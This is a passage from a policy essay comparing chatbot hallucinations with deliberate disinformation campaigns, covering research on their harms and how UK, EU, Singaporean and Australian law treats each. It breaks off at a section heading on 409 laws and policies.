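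This complicates the idea of an unintended falsehood. A campaign manager who tells a chatbot to win voters over with facts intends to persuade people, but she may sincerely want every claim to be true. A rule that requires intent to deceive would not cover her, although her instruction could make the chatbot produce several more falsehoods in every conversation. If she knows about these results and still has nobody check the claims, her conduct begins to look reckless.

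OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o lost five times as much accuracy as Llama did when the researchers told Llama to make things up, and OpenAI presumably did not want the loss. The comparison is rough because the models differ. But a provider can measure a new version's accuracy before releasing it, whatever the purpose of the new training was.

These effects may be smaller outside experiments, because the participants were paid and few voters will choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy. Among people who talked to GPT-4o in the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained a month later. More recent models are probably more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. A campaign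 that uses AI no longer needs to hire people who are good at arguing.

### How large is the harm?

Researchers disagree about how much false information changes what people do. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that public debate exaggerates this effect, often by quoting large numbers without giving the total they are part of. For example, before the 2016 US election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook. By one estimate, those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

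Exposure is also very uneven. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian influence accounts, and researchers found no link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. People who consume a lot of false and extreme content often already hold extreme views and seek that content out. Budak and colleagues add that much of the evidence linking social media to problems such as polarisation is only correlational. When researchers had Americans stop using Facebook, hostility between supporters of the two parties did not measurably change.

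They want platforms held accountable for showing false information to the small groups who see the most of it, because the risk of violence is greatest in those groups. They also warn that most of the data comes from the United States and Western Europe. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries outside the United States, so the harm elsewhere may be worse.

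In the same issue of Nature, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues called the fight against misinformation "valid, warranted and urgently required" (*Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, 2024). A few months later, three of them argued that misinformation has clear and measurable effects, and that playing these down could damage fact-based public debate (van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky, *Misinformation is a threat to society*, 2024).

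*Misinformation is a symptom*, a commentary on the article by Ecker and colleagues, accepts that false stories shape people's specific beliefs, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But it argues that deeper problems, such as polarisation and mistrust, lead people both to accept these stories and to refuse vaccines. If so, removing the stories might not get many more people vaccinated.

The headline experiments address part of this objection. The researchers randomly assigned headlines to participants, so existing mistrust cannot explain why some headlines lowered vaccination intentions more than others. However, a brief change in a survey answer does not show that someone would refuse a vaccine.

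The two sides are also partly counting different things. Duncan Watts is an author of both the vaccine study and the paper with Budak, and the results are compatible. Outright falsehoods were a tiny share of what people saw, so anyone who counts only those will find a small problem, but misleading stories from ordinary news outlets were common enough to matter.

This debate is mostly about social media, and the reassuring finding that false stories mainly reach people who look for them does not carry over to chatbot errors. People who ask an assistant who the pope is are not looking for false stories, so errors can reach people who would never visit a conspiracy website. But errors often point in different directions, while a campaign pushes everybody the same way. If one wrong answer makes a vaccine sound too dangerous and another makes it sound too safe, their effects on the vaccination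 rate may cancel out, even though each misleads the person who reads it. Intent may therefore be a better guide to harm done to elections or public health than to harm done to a particular firm or patient.

### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks that AI poses over the next five years. The study ran in late 2025 and used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can revise their answers. It used the categories of the AI Risk Repository, so the experts rated inadvertent false information and deliberate influence separately.

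The experts rated the severity of inadvertent false information at 3.44 out of 5 on average, the fifth highest score. They estimated a 12.8% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies took no new precautions. Deliberate influence was not among the five most severe risks, so its average score was at most 3.44.

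The order changed when the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Deliberate influence came third, chosen by 22.1%, and inadvertent false information was not in the top five. This may be because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, whereas everyone chose from the full list of concerns. People outside a field may think first of deliberate harm. The five highest severity scores were also close, all between 3.44 and 3.49.

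These ratings don't support the view that errors are a minor problem next to campaigns. But they are only opinions, and none of the measurements described above comes near a million deaths. The experts agreed more about who should act. For nearly all 24 risks, they assigned high responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose AI, and much less to users.

### The same falsehood from two sources

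None of these studies compared the same falsehood as an error and as part of a campaign. A reader who sees "Company X was sued for fraud" once, in the same words and from the same apparent source, would react the same way in both cases because she doesn't know the intention behind it. If campaigns do more harm, it must be because of how the people running them choose, deliver and repeat their claims.

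Researchers could show one group the sentence about the firm in a single chatbot answer and another group the same sentence in posts from several fake accounts over a week, then ask both groups whether they believed it and whether they would lend the firm money. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite research in which repetition made even highly implausible statements seem truer, so the second group would probably be harder to convince of the firm's innocence. A third group could see the chatbot's answer as often as the second group saw the posts. If the third group believed the claim as firmly as the second, repetition would explain the difference between the first two groups better than the number of accounts that seemed to support the claim.

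The experiment could also test corrections by telling some participants that a chatbot had made a mistake and others that a rival had lied. People might forgive the mistake and keep trusting the chatbot, or they might find the lie easier to reject because the liar had a motive.

An experiment like this would measure the effect of one exposure, but the calculation Allen and colleagues used also requires the number of exposures. Facebook gave them the number of views for every link, and only AI companies could supply the equivalent numbers for chatbots' false answers.

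## UK and EU online safety law

Researchers may be able to request some of those numbers in the European Union from January 2027, when they can apply to OpenAI for data about ChatGPT, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They gain this right because so many Europeans use ChatGPT's search function that the EU now counts it among the largest online services. The EU did not have to show that OpenAI intended or knew about any false answers. Under British criminal law, by contrast, a person who sends a false message commits an offence only if she knows that it is false and intends it to do harm.

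### The false communications offence

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* mostly regulates online services, but section 179 creates a crime that anyone in England, Wales or Northern Ireland can commit. It came into force on 31 January 2024 and carries up to six months in prison. It has four elements:

- The person sends a message, which includes posting or forwarding one online.
- The message conveys information that the person knows to be false.
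- The person intends it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience, meaning people who could foreseeably see the message or a later copy of it.
- The person has no reasonable excuse.

The table applies these elements to the invented lawsuit against Company X, to the rival firm that plants the same story on a web page, and to a hoaxer who makes up a chemical leak to frighten a town.

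| Element | Chatbot's provider | Rival | Hoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a message | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Knows that it is false | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intends psychological or physical harm to the audience | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Has no reasonable excuse | Irrelevant | Yes | Yes |

The provider meets neither the knowledge requirement nor the intent requirement. If Company X sends it the court records, the provider will meet the knowledge requirement, but it will still not intend to harm anybody.

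The company may not have sent a message either, because under the Act the provider of an internet service "by means of which" someone sends a communication is not the sender. Parliament presumably had in mind companies that carry other people's messages, and a court might treat a company differently if its own model composed the text.

The rival probably would not commit the offence either. He knows the story is false, but he wants Company X to lose business, and section 179 does not cover financial harm. The offence therefore excludes many deliberate lies as well as all honest errors. It also exempts recognised news publishers. If the business news site in the example is one, it would not commit the offence by publishing the story, even if it knew the story was false.

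The offence barely applies to foreign campaigns. When someone acts outside the UK, section 179 covers only people who normally live in England, Wales or Northern Ireland and companies formed under the law there. TigerWeb, the company in Crimea behind the Pravda network, falls outside both groups.

Prosecutors have not used the offence often. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, reports that prosecutors had charged 292 people with communications offences under the Act, citing figures The Telegraph obtained from the Crown Prosecution Service. Only 23 of the prosecutions were for false communications. Courts had convicted 67 people across all the offences.

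Two cases from the riots of summer 2024 show that a conviction can depend on whether the speaker knew the claim was false. The riots broke out after three girls were murdered in Southport and social media users falsely identified the attacker as a Muslim asylum seeker. A man in Derby pretended in a TikTok livestream that rioters were chasing him. He pleaded guilty to the offence and received three months in prison. Police in Cheshire arrested a woman who had posted a false name for the attacker, with the words "if this is true", but released her without charge for lack of evidence. The false name probably did much more damage than the livestream. But the man knew that nobody was chasing him, while prosecutors would have had to prove that the woman knew the name was wrong.

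### Foreign interference

State-backed operations fall under a different offence, foreign interference, in section 13 of the National Security Act 2023. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The person must engage in prohibited conduct, which can be a crime, coercion or a misrepresentation, and must act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. They must also intend a particular effect, such as interfering with how people take part in British politics, or be reckless about causing it.

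A misrepresentation is something that a reasonable person would consider false or misleading in a material way, and that its maker knows or intends to be so. It can concern the speaker's identity or consist of true information presented misleadingly. The International Burke Institute's articles were mostly genuine scholarship under false names, so they could qualify. A prosecutor would still have to connect the operators with a foreign power, and prompts written in Russian would not be enough.

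Suppose a chatbot invents a story about a British politician taking bribes. No foreign power is involved, and there is no misrepresentation because nobody knew or intended that the story was false. The provider may have been reckless about the effect on an election, but that does not make up for not knowing the story was false. If the chatbot had instead found the story on a Pravda site, the site's operators might have committed the offence, but the provider still would not have.

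### What platforms have to infer

Foreign interference is a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act. Social networks and search services must assess the risk that people will come across such content and take steps to prevent it. The false communications offence is not a priority offence, so a platform's main duty is to remove a post quickly once it learns the post is illegal.

Because a platform cannot put a user on trial to find out what she knew, the Act's *Part 11 Supplementary and general* requires it to consider whether it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the mental ones, and no reasonable grounds to infer a successful defence. If a bot produced the content, the platform applies this test to the person who may be assumed to control the bot.

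Relying on intent works reasonably well for a network of fake accounts that post text from a language model, because the platform can infer the operator's intent from behaviour, as Meta does. It does not work for a hallucination, because a user who posts a chatbot's false answer in good faith has no guilty mind, and neither does anyone at the company that built the chatbot. The post is lawful, and the Act does not require X or Facebook to remove it for adults.

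Earlier drafts of the Act went further and included duties on content that was lawful but harmful to adults. The government dropped these duties in 2022 after objections about free speech. In July 2025 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published a report on misinformation and the 2024 riots. It concluded that the Act would have made little difference to the spread of misleading posts in the summer of the riots, even if every part had been in force. The committee wanted platforms to show people less content that fact-checkers had found to be false, and it wanted new legislation for generative AI.

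The government replied in October 2025 that the Act already covers false information that is illegal or harmful to children. It also rejected new legislation on generative AI because the Act already covered AI-generated content. The first point is true, but it does not answer the committee's complaint about lawful posts that mislead adults. The government had to retreat from the second point within months.

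### The gap for chatbots

Ofcom enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, and its *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) sets out which chatbots it can regulate. The Act covers a chatbot if it is part of a service on which users share content with one another, if it searches more than one website or database, or if it can produce pornography. Other chatbots are outside the Act. When a user posts AI-generated text on a social network, the network has the same duties as if a person had written it.

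If a chatbot makes a false statement about Company X after searching the web, its provider therefore has duties under the Act. The provider may have none if the model makes the same statement from what it learned in training, although a model without search is more likely to make things up.

The gap became a political problem in early 2026, when people used Grok to create sexual images of real people. Ofcom investigated X but decided in February not to investigate xAI, which makes Grok, over the standalone Grok app. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, Ofcom made that decision because the Act covers search services and services where users share content, but not every chatbot.

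On 15 February the UK government (2026) announced an amendment to bring the remaining chatbots under rules on illegal content. Two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), conceded in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Online Safety Act had "an uneven application to generative AI services". Parliament passed the change in April as section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It allows ministers to extend the Online Safety Act's duties to any internet service that can generate AI content, including services based abroad. By 31 December 2026, ministers must either put draft regulations before Parliament or report on their progress.

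The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains why the Act contains a power to make rules rather than the rules themselves. Ministers wanted to consult first, and they expected to need duties designed for chatbots, which work differently from search engines and social networks. They may exempt some kinds of service or set thresholds. Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to 10% of global revenue, according to *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

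The power covers only illegal content and the use of AI to commit priority offences. Stephenson Harwood worries that dangerous but lawful output, such as encouragement to self-harm, could escape it. Nearly every hallucination could too. If a chatbot invents a voting deadline, its provider lacks the knowledge and intent that would make the answer a crime, so the answer is not illegal content.

Ministers could try to change this, because the power extends to the provisions of the Online Safety Act that mention bots, including the rule about whose state of mind counts. But choosing a different person would help only if that person knew the answer was false, and nobody knows that when an AI hallucinates.

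### Size and systemic risk in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a set of duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population. Under Article 34, such a service must look for systemic risks at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature that is likely to affect those risks critically. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, sort the risks into four categories:

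- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- risks to civic discourse and elections
- harm to minors and to public well-being, which includes public health

The risks can come from the design of the service, how it functions or how people use it. The assessment must also consider how "intentional manipulation" of the service, such as through fake accounts or automated misuse, affects those risks. Intent therefore matters as one possible cause of a risk, but the duty does not depend on it. OpenAI has to assess both the risk that its chatbot repeats a page the Pravda network planted, which involves manipulation, and the risk that it makes up a polling date, which comes from how the service functions.

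Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, such as changes to algorithms, the interface or the terms of use. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching these duties. It does not fine anyone for an individual false answer, and Company X could not use Article 34 to get compensation for a lost loan, because one firm's loss is not a society-wide harm.

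Hacker and colleagues argue that the DSA overlooks hallucinations on a large scale, although they think it identifies systemic risk better than the EU's newer AI Act. The Commission, however, has treated hallucinations as a matter for the DSA since March 2024. That month it asked Google Search, Microsoft's Bing and six social media and video services how they were reducing the risks of generative AI, naming hallucinations, viral deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. In May it threatened to fine Microsoft for not handing over internal documents about Bing's AI features.

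The Commission's election guidelines from the same spring were more specific, recommending that AI answers about voting rely on official sources as far as possible and accurately represent any source they cite. Article 34 does not use the word "hallucination", but its list of risks is broad enough to include the effects of false answers. Hacker and colleagues have a better case if they mean that the DSA gives no guidance on how many false answers amount to a systemic risk.

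### ChatGPT as a search engine

Those questions went to services that were already very large by the DSA's definition. The Commission added ChatGPT to this group on 31 August 2026 by designating it a very large online search engine. It is the first generative AI service with this status, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission will supervise ChatGPT together with the Irish media regulator.

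The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function each month, more than three times the threshold. With that many users, even rare errors affect many people. If one in a thousand received a seriously wrong answer about an election in a given month, that would be about 159,000 people.

Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, and it is still unclear whether the new duties cover them. The Commission designated "ChatGPT" without separating its functions. But OpenAI told PYMNTS, a news site on payments and technology, that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" (PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*). OpenAI could build on that statement to argue that the rest of the product is exempt. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related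 system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess anyway.

The argument for also counting answers written without a search is stronger, at least for false answers. The same model writes the reply either way, and the user sees it in the same window. If only answers based on a search counted, OpenAI could leave its least reliable answers out of the assessment.

Grok is built into X, which the Commission designated in 2023, so X must assess Grok along with the rest of its service. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network "as Grok is" (Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). The provider of a separate chatbot with a few million users does not have to make such an assessment, even if the chatbot specialises in medical advice and is often wrong.

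The DSA also limits a company's liability for content its users post. A court in Munich has considered whether that protection extends to text the company's own AI has written.

### A code for disinformation

In July 2025 a voluntary code on disinformation became part of the DSA's system as the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had signed an earlier version, and X had left it in 2023. The signatories' commitments include keeping advertising money away from disinformation, acting against fake accounts and giving researchers access to data. Independent auditors check each year whether the very large services have kept their commitments. The Commission can treat participation as a sign that a company is reducing its risks.

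Despite its name, the code covers honest mistakes, because its definition of disinformation includes misinformation. Its commitments on AI are narrower and deal mainly with deepfakes and manipulative practices, not with a model's own errors. Companies can also choose which commitments to accept. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or to YouTube videos.

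### The duty of accuracy in data protection law

Article 5 of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires companies of any size to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This duty applies whether or not the error was deliberate.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this was true, but the answer included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and to fine the company.

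By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave that answer about Holmen, but noyb argued that the false information could still be in the model. Regulators have disagreed about this. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data. If so, only the outputs would need correcting, and a filter might be enough.

An earlier complaint by noyb concerned a much less serious error. ChatGPT repeatedly got a public figure's date of birth wrong, as one would expect with a fact that rarely appears in training text. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers about the person, but this would also have blocked true information. The case shows that even a simple fact can be hard to correct in a model, though OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT to answer "I don't know".

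In May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes is not enough to satisfy the duty of accuracy. It noted that users are likely to take the answers as accurate, and that a company cannot excuse itself by saying that accuracy is technically impossible.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, that a regulator can fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach. The regulator can order the company to correct data without showing fault. This division is sensible because Holmen needs the correction however careful OpenAI was, while a fine is meant to punish. The fault requirement also gives noyb's complaints more force over time, since a company that has already received several will find it harder to deny negligence.

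The duty has a large gap because the GDPR protects only living people. It would help a director of Company X whom a chatbot accused of fraud, but not the company itself.

### Hallucination in the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines differently from the DSA. Hacker and colleagues explain that the Act's definition depends on the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations.

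In July 2025 the Commission received a voluntary code of practice that shows providers how to comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks that providers of these models must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A tendency to hallucinate appears only in an appendix, in a list of traits that providers should consider as possible sources of risk. The code sets no maximum error rate and does not require a model to abstain from answering when it is unsure.

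The code thus treats deliberate manipulation as a danger in itself and error as a possible contributor to other dangers. Hacker and colleagues object that large-scale hallucination can be a systemic risk even when it does not come from the most advanced models. They propose judging systemic risk by the scale of the damage, whether there is collective harm beyond individual harm, whether the harm is irreversible, and whether it can spread in hard-to-predict ways.

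Grok's false claim in 2024 about American ballot deadlines fits these criteria well. Posts repeating it reached millions of people, and users spread the error further than the chatbot could have alone. The harm would have affected an election as well as individual voters, and people who miss an election cannot vote in it later. None of this depended on how much computing power xAI had used. But most hallucinations would not meet the criteria. ChatGPT's story about Holmen was terrible for him, but it did not threaten an institution. A systemic duty would therefore have to operate alongside individual remedies, such as those under the GDPR and EU product liability law.

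### Does regulation of falsehood threaten free expression?

The Free Speech Union says section 179 has become known as a "fake news" offence. People may keep quiet about something they believe if they fear the police will doubt their sincerity, and a woman in Cheshire was arrested but not charged. The exemption for news publishers is also unfair, because a newspaper can knowingly print a falsehood that one of its readers could go to prison for posting.

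The reply is that the offence is narrow, because it requires proof that the sender knew the message was false and intended to cause harm. There had been only 23 prosecutions by the time of the Telegraph's figures. The offence also replaced a broader one, which covered knowingly false messages sent to cause annoyance or inconvenience. These points address the concern about convictions better than the concern about arrests. Higson-Bliss, a legal scholar at Keele University, argues that the new offence will not overcome many of the problems with the old ones.

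The DSA carries no prison sentences, but "civic discourse" is a vague term, and Hacker and colleagues cite critics who fear that this leaves the term's interpretation open to political pressure. Platforms may hide lawful posts to please the Commission. Defenders can answer that the DSA does not make platforms remove false but lawful posts, and that Article 34 requires them to assess risks to freedom of expression. This is only partly reassuring, because a company has more reason to fear a fine for doing too little than for doing too much.

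The objection is much weaker for a chatbot's own errors. Requiring OpenAI to make ChatGPT abstain more often would not silence any citizen, though it could reduce the information people receive if the model began refusing questions it could have answered. In *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI*, Şimşek (2026) would keep criminal law for harmful uses such as fraud, impersonation and electoral interference, and rely on other rules for the design of AI systems. That division seems right because the threat of prison can deter people from lying but does not make a model more accurate.

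### Is the enforcement strong enough?

Others complain that these laws achieve too little. The Commission opened its first formal DSA case, against X, in December 2023 and did not issue a fine until December 2025. The €120 million fine concerned X's paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers data, not false posts. Hacker and colleagues also cite scholars who fear that the AI Act's duties about systemic risk could become "risk theatre", in which companies produce long assessments and change little.

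Non-legal pressure has sometimes worked faster than the law. Şimşek describes how Apple suspended its AI-written news summaries in January 2025 after the BBC complained that false notifications had appeared under its name. Apple acted to protect its reputation, and the BBC did not have to prove that anyone had known the notifications were false. But a wronged individual has much less influence over Apple than the BBC does.

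Defenders of the DSA can reply that it has so far mainly provided information and access, which have to come before good enforcement. A regulator cannot tell whether OpenAI has reduced false answers about elections until it knows how common they are. The Commission can now investigate how ChatGPT works, and independent auditors will review OpenAI's compliance. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and that other researchers have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is already using the right to request internal data to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites.

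This reply is convincing only for the next year or two. OpenAI's first risk assessment as a very large search engine should show whether the company measures how often ChatGPT gives wrong answers about voting and health. If it does not, the Commission could find a breach of Article 34 without proving that anyone had lied. Ofcom has no equivalent power over a chatbot's lawful errors, and the regulations ministers can now make would not give it one.

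## Laws on false information in Singapore, Australia and worldwide

Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (POFMA) lets a government minister order a person to correct an online statement even if the person had every reason to believe it. The order depends mainly on whether the statement is false, whereas the British offence of false communications depends on what the speaker knew and intended, and the EU's systemic duties depend on the size of a service.

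### Correction without fault

A minister can order a correction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister thinks a correction is in the public interest. A statement of fact is one that a reasonable person would take as a representation of fact. It counts as false if any part of it is false or misleading, even if only because of its context. The public interest includes protecting security, public health and elections, and preventing a loss of public confidence in the government.

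The order is called a correction direction. The recipient must publish a notice that the statement is false, the government's version of the facts, or both, but can leave the original online. The minister can also order the recipient to take the statement down, again without having to show fault. POFMA's criminal offences have stricter requirements for state of mind.

| Measure | What the person must have known or intended | Maximum penalty for an individual |
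|---|---|---|
| Order to correct or take down a statement | Nothing | None for obeying |
| Disobeying the order | No reasonable excuse for disobeying | 12 months in prison and a fine of S$20,000 |
| Communicating a harmful falsehood | Knew, or had reason to believe, that it was false and likely to cause a listed harm | 5 years and S$50,000 |
| The same, with a bot or fake account to speed its spread | The same | 10 years and S$100,000 |
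| Making a bot to spread a falsehood | Intended to spread a false statement with it | 3 years and S$30,000, or double if a listed harm is likely |

"Reason to believe" is an objective standard, so the main offence extends beyond knowing falsehoods towards negligence. A person who had no reason to doubt a rumour commits no crime by posting it, but a minister can still order her to correct it. EU data protection law similarly requires fault for fines but not for orders to correct data.

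### A prison story and its correction

In *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021), the Singapore Court of Appeal reviewed an order over a claim about executions. Lawyers for Liberty, a Malaysian campaign group, had alleged that officers at Changi Prison had instructions to break a prisoner's neck by kicking it if the rope snapped during a hanging. The group's source was an unnamed officer. The Online Citizen, a Singaporean news site, reported the allegation the same day, attributed it to the group, noted that the officer was unnamed and said it had asked the Ministry of Home Affairs for comment.

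| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2020 | The site publishes its article |
| 22 January | The Minister for Home Affairs orders a correction by 8 a.m. the next day, and the site asks the minister to cancel the order |
| 24 January | The minister refuses |
| 28 January | The site applies to the High Court |
| Later in 2020 | The High Court dismisses the application |
| 8 October 2021 | The Court of Appeal dismisses the site's appeal |

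The correction notice had to appear at the top of the article. It stated that the article contained false statements by Lawyers for Liberty and that the prison service used none of the alleged steps. It also linked to a government page. An appeal does not suspend a correction direction, so this one stayed in force for more than 20 months before the final ruling.

The site had told the minister that it never vouched for the allegation, but this made no difference in court. According to *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA*, a case summary from the Singapore Judiciary, the judges considered how readers could understand the article and disregarded what its publisher intended. Even a neutral report of someone else's false claim can therefore lead to a correction direction.

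The Court of Appeal also held that the recipient must first show a reasonable suspicion that the order is wrong, for example because the statement is true. The minister must then answer that case, and the court decides which side is more likely to be right. A High Court judge had earlier put the burden on the minister, partly because ministers usually have much better information. His concern applies to the prison story, because a news site cannot inspect an execution chamber. But a site that repeats such a serious allegation from one anonymous source has little reason to object to publishing a denial. It has a stronger objection to presenting the denial as established fact.

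In the same judgment, the court ruled on orders against the Singapore Democratic Party, which had written of "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs getting retrenched", meaning redundancies among professionals, managers, executives and technicians. The Minister for Manpower read this as a claim that the number of redundancies was rising, and found that claim false. The High Court rejected the minister's reading for ignoring the word "proportion", but upheld the order on another reading. The Court of Appeal accepted the minister's reading because a significant part of the audience would have understood the sentence that way.

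Redundancy figures are easy to check, but someone must first decide what a statement about them means. Under Singapore's POFMA, a minister can act if any reasonable reading of a statement is false. Verifiability is therefore a less neutral test than it seems, because the minister can choose the reading that is easiest to refute.

### Could an order reach a chatbot's answer?

Singapore passed POFMA three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but its definitions may cover chatbots. If a chatbot gave a user in Singapore the wrong polling date, that would be a false statement of fact, and a minister could easily think it worth correcting. Under the current text on Singapore Statutes Online, a statement is "communicated" if it is available to even one user over the internet, so a private conversation probably counts.

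It is less clear that the chatbot's provider communicated the statement. POFMA exempts companies that merely provide an "internet intermediary service", which gives people access to material from third parties or shows them an index of search results. A sentence that a model wrote does not fit that description well. POFMA also exempts services that supply computing power or software, such as cloud computing. A provider whose model runs inside another company's chatbot might rely on this second exemption, in which case the minister could try to act against that other company instead.

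If the chatbot had repeated a planted page, its provider would look more like a search engine. A minister could then use a targeted correction direction, which requires an intermediary to show a notice to users who access the material. The minister would not have to show in either case that anyone at the company knew of the error. POFMA could therefore apply to hallucinations that British law on illegal content does not cover.

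The remedy would need some adapting for chatbots. A notice at the top of an article reaches everyone who opens it later, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. The minister can require the notice beside any "substantially similar statement", so the provider would need a filter that recognised reworded versions of the error. If no filter could do this, the provider could ask a court to set the order aside as technically impossible to obey. The minister can also specify who must receive the notice. That could include users who had already received the wrong date, if the provider still had records of their conversations.

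POFMA's criminal offences are unlikely to apply to the provider. The main one covers people who act in order to communicate the false statement, and nobody at the company was trying to give a wrong date. A chatbot may well count as a "bot", which POFMA defines as a program for running automated tasks, but making a bot is a crime only if the maker intends it to spread a falsehood. A person who built a chatbot to mislead voters about the date would commit that offence.

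### Australia's two definitions

In September 2024 the Australian government introduced a bill that would have placed duties on platforms and not on the people who post. Fraser and Murphy (2024), in *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024*, a briefing for the Australian Parliament, list four conditions for misinformation:

- The content contains information that is "reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive".
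- A digital service provides it to at least one user in Australia.
- It is reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm.
- No exclusion applies, such as those for satire and professional news.

Disinformation had to meet the same conditions. In addition, either there had to be grounds to suspect that the person spreading it intended to deceive, or it had to spread through inauthentic behaviour, such as a network of bots posing as people.

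The bill listed six kinds of serious harm, including interference with elections, harm to public health and imminent harm to the economy. The harm also had to have far-reaching consequences for the community or severe consequences for an individual. A false report about Company X might have qualified if it threatened confidence in financial markets, but the loss of one loan would not have been enough.

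Most of the duties were the same for misinformation and disinformation. Platforms would have had to publish information about how they managed the risks and handled complaints. The media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, could have approved industry codes or, if those failed, set its own standards. A company that broke a standard could have faced a fine of up to 5% of its annual turnover. But a code or standard could have required a platform to remove content or exclude a user only when disinformation involved inauthentic behaviour. A false polling date likely to cause serious harm would have had these results:

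| How the false date spreads on a platform | Label in the bill | Could a code or standard require removal? |
|---|---|---|
| A user who believes it posts it | Misinformation | No |
| A user copies it from a chatbot in good faith | Misinformation | No |
| A user posts it under her own name, knowing that it is false | Disinformation | No |
| Someone spreads it through a network of bots posing as voters | Disinformation | Yes |

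Intent to deceive therefore changed how the bill classified false content, but did not by itself allow the regulator to require its removal. Like Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the bill did not provide for removing a lie posted by someone acting alone. Some Australian academics wanted to drop the distinction between misinformation and disinformation because both can do the same harm. The UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression has considered it important to keep the distinction, even though intent is difficult to determine.

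Critics focused on the verifiability test. Anne Twomey, a law professor, pointed out that experts can disagree and consensus can change. The Australian Human Rights Commission asked how platforms should treat information that was accurate when posted but later became inaccurate. It also said it was unclear whether "information" included opinions. These objections matter little for a polling date, which an electoral authority can confirm, but they matter a good deal for claims about a new virus.

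Critics also expected platforms to delete too much. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee (2024) recorded a parliamentary committee's warning that the bill gave platforms incentives to remove doubtful posts but none to respect free expression. Limiting compulsory removal to inauthentic behaviour did not solve this problem, because a platform worried about fines could still choose to delete an honest person's post.

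The bill passed the lower house but lacked the votes to pass the Senate, and the government withdrew it in November 2024. The conservative Coalition opposed it, although it had planned its own misinformation law when it was in government. Its spokesman, David Coleman, called the bill "censorship laws", according to ABC News' *Australia withdraws a misinformation bill after critics compare it to censorship*. The Greens and the independent and minor-party senators did not support it either, as the Albany Advertiser's *Misinformation laws dumped as Albanese Government realises it won't pass Senate* reports. No court or regulator ever applied the bill's definitions, so its defeat reflects politics and does not show whether a test of verifiable falsity can work. The Australian Government's (2024) withdrawal statement mentioned narrower plans, including a law on truth in political advertising.

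### What 409 laws and policies target

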